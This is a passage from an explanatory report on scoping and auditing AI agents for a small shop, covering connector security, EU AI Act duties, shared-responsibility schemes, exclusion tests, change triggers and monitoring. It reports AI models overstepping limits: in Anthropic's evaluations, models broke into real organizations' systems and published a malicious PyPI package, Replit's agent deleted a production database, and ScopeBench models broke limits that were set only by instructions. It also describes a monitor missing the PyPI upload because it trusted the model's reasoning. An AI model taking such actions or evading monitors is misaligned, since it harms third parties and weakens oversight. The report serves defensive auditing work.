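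Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger survey. Many servers use a fixed key instead, so neither figure is the share open to anyone. Padilla also reports that 41.6% of 464 servers had disappeared three days later, and concludes that developers put servers online without a security review. Some may have been experiments that their owners switched off. Nine of the missing servers had critical flaws, so their owners may have fixed the flaws or taken the servers down because of them.

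A large carrier's connector is probably safer than the average server in these surveys, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a connector's login process is sound just because the connector follows a common standard. The shop's own software may also be at fault. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 vulnerabilities among 119 public records. These affected connectors, the programs that call them, and the kits that developers build with. The shop's auditor can examine the shop's own software without anyone's permission.

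### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes suppliers share some responsibility for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added AI models by name to the list of parts, alongside tools, services and components. It also added breaches of this duty to the Act's list of offenses that lead to fines.

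According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The duty starts later, on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the changes by the law firm A&O Shearman, advises companies that use or modify other firms' AI to review their contracts.

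The support agent is probably not a high-risk system, because it answers questions about parcels. Article 25 would then not require any supplier to sign an agreement with the shop, and a customer whose address leaked would still hold the shop responsible. If the shop used a similar agent to rank job applicants, it could insist on an agreement with the model provider. Splitting the work among several components would not avoid the high-risk label if the European Commission keeps to its draft guidelines. According to Pinsent Masons, the guidelines treat components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

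The duty has limits even for high-risk systems. A written agreement on technical access could let the shop's auditor test the model, but Article 25 doesn't require anyone to carry out an audit. It is also unclear how far up the supply chain the duty extends, for example whether it covers the model provider's cloud host. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The exemption is fair to volunteers, who could hardly negotiate with every company that downloads their work, but it means a firm that builds on a free connector has no right to the supplier's help.

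Article 25(2) covers a firm that turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank applicants. That firm legally becomes the provider, and the original provider must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and allow access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers will probably add this restriction to their terms, since they lose very little by doing so.

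### STAR for AI and its division of controls

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, runs a voluntary scheme called STAR for AI that can show which firm is responsible for which control. The scheme's controls are in the CSA's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), a free spreadsheet that listed 243 of them in October 2025. The matrix assigns each control to one kind of provider or shares it among several, according to the CSA's *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*. Five roles have their own guidelines.

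| Role | What the firm does | Who has the role in the shop's chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud service provider | Runs the underlying computers | The model provider's cloud host |
| Model provider | Trains and distributes models | The model provider |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects and manages models | A router, if the vendor uses one |
| Application provider | Builds applications on models | The shop and the bookkeeping vendor |
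| AI customer | Uses AI services from others | The shop, as a user of the vendor's agent |

The carrier doesn't fit any of these roles well, because it neither builds nor uses AI in this chain, yet its answer can cause a refund. The guidelines partly make up for this by covering connections from the side of the firms that do fit a role. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* calls for a platform's audit policy to include its links to other software.

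The matrix could have exposed the screening gap between the shop and the vendor. If both firms had completed the CSA's questionnaire about the same connection, each would have marked the screening of customers' words as the other's job, and anyone comparing the answers would have noticed. But firms assess themselves at the scheme's first level, so the answers would show which firm had accepted responsibility for a control, but not whether the control worked.

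Firms can also choose how much of the chain to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Can GenAI Services Be Trusted?* proposed that an evaluation cover "one or more" of five parts: cloud infrastructure, models, orchestrated services, applications and data. The vendor could therefore submit its application and leave out the model it runs on, much as it did in its SOC 2 report.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, has published an alternative to the CSA's division of responsibilities. Its *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has five layers, including one for the model supply chain. If the model provider followed one scheme and the vendor the other, the shop would have to match their answers control by control to find out which controls both had left to somebody else.

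## Testing the boundary and keeping it current

Someone still has to check that the controls work, even if every firm in the chain agrees on who operates each one. Under the reach rule, the shop may leave a component out of scope only if tested controls block every path between it and the customer database or the refund interface. The shop therefore has to test each exclusion and retest it when the agent changes.

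### How to test an exclusion

The tester acts as an attacker who has already taken over the excluded component, and tries from there to change what the agent does and to obtain protected data. Watching whether the agent contacts the component would prove much less, because an attacker wouldn't wait for the agent to make contact.

After the redesign, the bookkeeping vendor's agent receives only the nightly file of refund dates, amounts and numbers. The shop could give its tester a copy of the vendor's login and ask for five attempts to get past that limit.

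| Attempt | Result that supports the exclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Put a customer's name where the refund number belongs | The program that writes the file rejects the name |
| Save an altered file in the shared folder | The folder refuses it |
| Open the shop's other folders with the vendor's login | The login doesn't work there |
| Connect to the agent application from the vendor's side | The firewall refuses |
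| Use the access token from the old direct connection | The shop's software rejects the token |

The last attempt is easy to forget, because replacing a connection doesn't cancel its old token. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the intruder used a key that the company had removed from public view but never revoked.

A failed attempt can also mislead the tester. If the database doesn't respond, the firewall may have blocked the request, or the database may have been down for maintenance. The tester can find out which by sending the same request from the agent application at the same time, since that request should succeed if the database is running.

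The number of attempts a tester needs depends on what blocks the action. A firewall normally treats identical requests identically, so a few attempts for each rule are enough. A model may refuse an instruction on one attempt and follow it on the next. If an agent follows the instructions in a certain hostile email 5% of the time, one attempt will probably miss the problem. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 attempts and 95% for 60.

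### Enforced limits and written ones

The shop's agent can issue refunds up to $200. That limit might be built into the refund interface's code or only stated in the agent's standing instructions. To find out, the tester can bypass the model and send the refund interface a request for $201, using the agent's access token. If the interface pays, the limit depends entirely on the model following its instructions. In ScopeBench, models often broke limits that were set only by instructions.

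Many products offer both kinds of limit. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 16 let people set which tools, files, networks or accounts the agent may use. They also compared how hard the limits are to bypass.

| Where the limit is | Example | What an attacker needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
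| Instructions to the model | A file of rules in ordinary language | Text that makes the model ignore the rules |
| The agent application | A list of blocked commands | A bug in the application or a successful prompt injection |
| The operating system | A restriction on which folders a program can open | A flaw in the operating system |
| A separate virtual computer or container | A disposable machine for each task | A way to break out of it |
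| The cloud platform | Account permissions that the platform checks | The most difficult attack, in the survey's ranking |

Most products with such settings combine two or three of these layers, so an auditor should ask which layer enforces the limit that an exclusion depends on. For example, a product may run in a well-built container but still rely on a written rule to keep the agent out of one folder inside it.

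Wang and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have missed protections that vendors don't describe. They also assume in their ranking that each layer is set up properly. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They attribute the incident to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose settings let the agent write to production systems during a development task.

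Permissions also tend to grow. Most products that let users change the limits during a session let them widen the limits but not narrow them. A user who clicks "always allow" to stop an interruption makes a lasting change, often without realizing it. Wang and colleagues found no product that shows users how far their permissions have widened during a session. If the shop's employees can approve actions this way, the permissions in use by June may be much broader than the ones the auditor tested in January. The shop should regularly export the current permissions and compare them with the audited ones.

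### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied for months on a boundary that nobody had checked. It tests new models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a computer and retrieve hidden text. In exercises built by a partner company, Irregular, the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

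Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. In one exercise, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it. In another, a model reached a company's database containing several hundred rows of production data. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic's later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident, from January 2026.

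Several parts of the set-up failed, and simple checks could have caught most of them.

| What failed | Check that could have caught it |
| --- | --- |
| Machines in the exercises had live internet connections | Try to open a public website from every machine before starting |
| The instructions stated that there was no internet access | Compare the statement with the result of that attempt |
| No instructions listed the systems that the model could attack | Read the instructions and look for the list |
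| A fictional company had the same name as a real website | Look up the name |
| Staff generally reviewed only a sample of the records, after the runs | Stop a run when it contacts an address outside the exercise |

A tester can try to open a website in less than a minute, but would have to do so from every machine. The open connections were on machines that the models used during the exercises, so checking only the computer running the model might have missed them. Anthropic agrees that careful checks of every route to the internet, along with live monitoring, would have revealed the problem sooner.

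In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. But it still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. An auditor could have checked that isolation without predicting how the models would behave.

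Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what changed afterward. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to:

- verify the isolation before every evaluation
- have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it, under close human supervision and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds
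- confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model with no permitted way to finish often looks for another way
- state the scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", in place of a claim, such as "You do not have internet access"

An instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open. A false claim does extra damage because it gives the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the simulation. The shop could make the same mistake by telling its agent that "all messages in this inbox come from verified customers". It should tell the agent to treat every message as unverified, and enforce the refund limit in software in case the agent trusts one anyway.

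### What a record has to state about its coverage

Anthropic's search for incidents also had a scope problem. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a set of runs with internet access that the review had missed, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from work unrelated to hacking, and found no other incidents as serious.

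The July count was accurate for the runs that Anthropic had searched, but readers could easily have taken it as a count for all of Anthropic's tests. Ghanem and Al-Bander's "declared-scope predicate" is meant to prevent such misreadings by requiring a record to state its completeness, population and exclusions.

The web-page measurements behind that rule, which left out 82 of 3,413 addresses, also show how a poor check can miss changes. The provider found 298 pages whose fingerprints had changed between visits, but 294 of them were the same length as before. A check that compared only lengths would have missed almost 99% of the changes. Such a check should therefore record "same length" rather than "unchanged".

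Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade evidence by who could have altered it without detection, but they keep coverage separate from that grade. A signature can prove that nobody has edited a log, but not that the log includes every event. Under their protocol, the final report also gives the share of important records whose scope is declared.

For the test of the vendor's nightly file, the shop's record might contain these entries:

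| Question | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Did the test finish? | Four of five attempts finished. The firewall attempt stopped when the test computer lost its connection. |
| What was the population? | All three fields in the file, and both accounts the vendor held at the shop on 3 March. |
| What did the tester exclude, and why? | The vendor's own computers, because the vendor did not permit tests there. |

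A manager who saw only "nightly file tested, no problems found" would probably exclude the vendor's agent from the audit. With the full record, the manager can see that somebody has to repeat the firewall attempt first.

The shop could still declare its population wrongly, as Anthropic did by accident in July. An auditor needs a second source to catch this. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest comparing the list of an agent's tools and credentials with the firm's login system, its store of secrets and the settings of the gateway that the agent's calls pass through. If the shop lists two accounts for the vendor and the login system shows three, the test missed an account.

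### Changes that should reopen the scope

A test result describes the agent on the day of the test. The shop needs a list of changes that require it to review the scope again before customers use the changed agent.

| Change | Example for the support agent | What the shop should redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | The agent can now change delivery addresses | Add the tool and its arrows to the map, and check what it makes possible in combination with the others |
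| Wider permission | The database token can now edit records as well as read them | Repeat every test that relied on the narrower permission |
| New model version | The provider replaces the hosted model | Repeat the tests whose results depend on the model's choices |
| New data source | The agent starts reading product reviews | Test the agent with hostile reviews |
| New sub-agent | A helper agent starts drafting replies | List the helper's own tools, permissions and suppliers |
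| Change at a supplier | The carrier marks parcels "lost" after 10 days, not 30 | Check whether the refund rules still make sense |
| Change to a blocking control | An engineer adds a comment field to the dashboard's feed | Put the dashboard in scope until the feed passes its test again |

Most of these checks are small. A new model version doesn't add an arrow to the map, so the shop can keep its scope and repeat only the tests that involve the model. A new sub-agent may add a dozen arrows, some to firms the shop has never dealt with. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's replies needs no check. But if an important limit exists only in the standing instructions, any edit to those instructions could remove it and should count as a change to a control.

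Repairs belong on the list too. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its model-training environments for about a month, after faults began accumulating faster than staff could fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments, and each one it repaired had to pass a new review before the company used it again.

Software can detect many of the changes. The shop could compare the agent's current tools, permissions, model version and network rules with the tested ones every night, and alert an engineer to any difference. It should compare the full definition of each tool, because the name can stay the same while the commands change, as happened with Cursor. It should also record which settings and filters actually loaded. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a package can load a reduced set of rules without any change to its name or version.

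The nightly comparison can't detect a change inside the carrier's computers. The shop depends on the carrier to announce such changes, or on regular tests with parcels whose location the shop already knows.

### Yearly audits and quarterly tests

If the shop makes two changes from the list each month, a yearly audit will be about 24 changes out of date by the next one. Auditing the whole agent after every change would cost far too much. The segmentation tests in PCI DSS are a cheaper example to follow, and a firm's own staff can run them at fixed intervals and after any change.

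The shop could do the same and have its auditor examine the process once a year. The auditor would take the full list of changes from the shop's release logs, because a list of tested changes would omit any the shop forgot to test. The auditor would then select some changes and ask for the test record of each. Between audits, customers would still rely on the shop's own tests, but they would know whether an independent auditor had found those tests reliable.

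AIUC-1, the standard for single agents, assigns more of the testing to third parties. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the agent keeps up its quarterly tests. A service listing on AWS says auditors review the operational controls once a year. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require a firm to appoint third parties to test for harmful and out-of-scope outputs every three months.

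However, the test dates don't depend on when changes are made. At two changes a month, about six would accumulate between tests. If the shop connected a new payment tool the day after a test, customers could use it for almost three months before an outside tester saw it. A firm with an AIUC-1 certificate should therefore keep its own list of triggers and use the quarterly tests to check the results.

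### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Under *Article 43* of the Act (European Commission), the system must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

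Suppose a firm buys a high-risk system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs and later uses it to choose employees for promotion, adding attendance records and an analysis of video interviews. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a vendor makes a substantial modification by only replacing the underlying model with a newer version, even if this changes the system's accuracy considerably. A new model version always leads to new tests on the shop's list, but under the Act the answer depends partly on what the provider wrote in the first assessment.

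This gives providers an incentive to describe future changes broadly. For systems that keep learning after release, the Act explicitly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. That is sensible for a system that adjusts itself every day, but a provider that documents nearly every possible change in advance will seldom need a new assessment. Even when one is needed, it may not involve an outside assessor. Under Article 43 as it stood before the July 2026 amendments, providers of most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list, including those for hiring, assessed their own systems.

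The definition can also miss risks that arise between systems. In Schnurr's example, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. The maker of the first system updates it, as planned in its assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives scores that differ from those in its tests, and it may perform worse although nobody has altered it. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. The carrier's new meaning of "lost" would affect the shop in the same way, so the shop's list includes changes at suppliers.

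Many small updates can add up to a large one. Schnurr suggests that regulators could require a periodic check of whether a series of minor updates has become substantial, though he notes that this would add to providers' work. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or commented on the series his paper belongs to, and they would benefit from his advice to leave routine updates alone. The periodic check is still a good idea. If the shop raised its $200 refund limit by 10% five times, each increase might look too small to matter, but the limit would reach $322. The shop should compare each change with the last audited version rather than the previous month's.

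The Act considers purpose, which the shop's list leaves out. If managers started using the agent's notes to decide which customers to ban, every component and permission could stay the same, but the harm from a mistake would be much greater. A new use should therefore also trigger a review of the scope.

According to *Article 96* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission had not yet published them when Schnurr wrote in June 2026, and he asked that they include lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial.

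### Continuous monitoring and its blind spots

Monitoring can catch harmful actions between tests, including some that no tester thought to test for. A monitor can be a simple rule, such as one that raises an alarm when the agent contacts an unknown address, or another AI model that reviews the agent's actions.

A wider search can be expensive. For its own, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million records flagged by the scan. These were only about 2% of the total, but far more than people could have read. A small firm has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the shop's agent handles 1,000 emails a day and a monitor wrongly flags 2% of them, employees must check 20 false alarms a day, or 600 a month. If the monitor also flags one wrongful refund a month, they may well dismiss it as another false alarm.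 Anthropic's own reviewers did this with some correct warnings about faulty training environments.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to report a monitor's false alarm rate alongside its detection rate, because a monitor that flagged everything would detect every real problem.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. A filter from one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the malicious PyPI package. It classified the actions as harmless because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

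A monitor that relies on the agent's explanation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake. A second model may not help much if the two are similar. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A rule that blocks connections to unknown addresses doesn't depend on the agent's explanation, and it would have stopped the upload to PyPI. But it would not stop the shop's agent from paying a refund that wasn't owed, because the agent would be using a permitted tool. To catch that, the shop could have a separate program compare each refund with the order and the carrier's records.

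The shop should test its monitors the way it tests its other controls, by planting known violations and counting how many each monitor finds. It should also add the monitors to its map. A monitor that reads every email and customer record receives protected data, so the reach rule puts it in scope, along with any outside firm that runs it.
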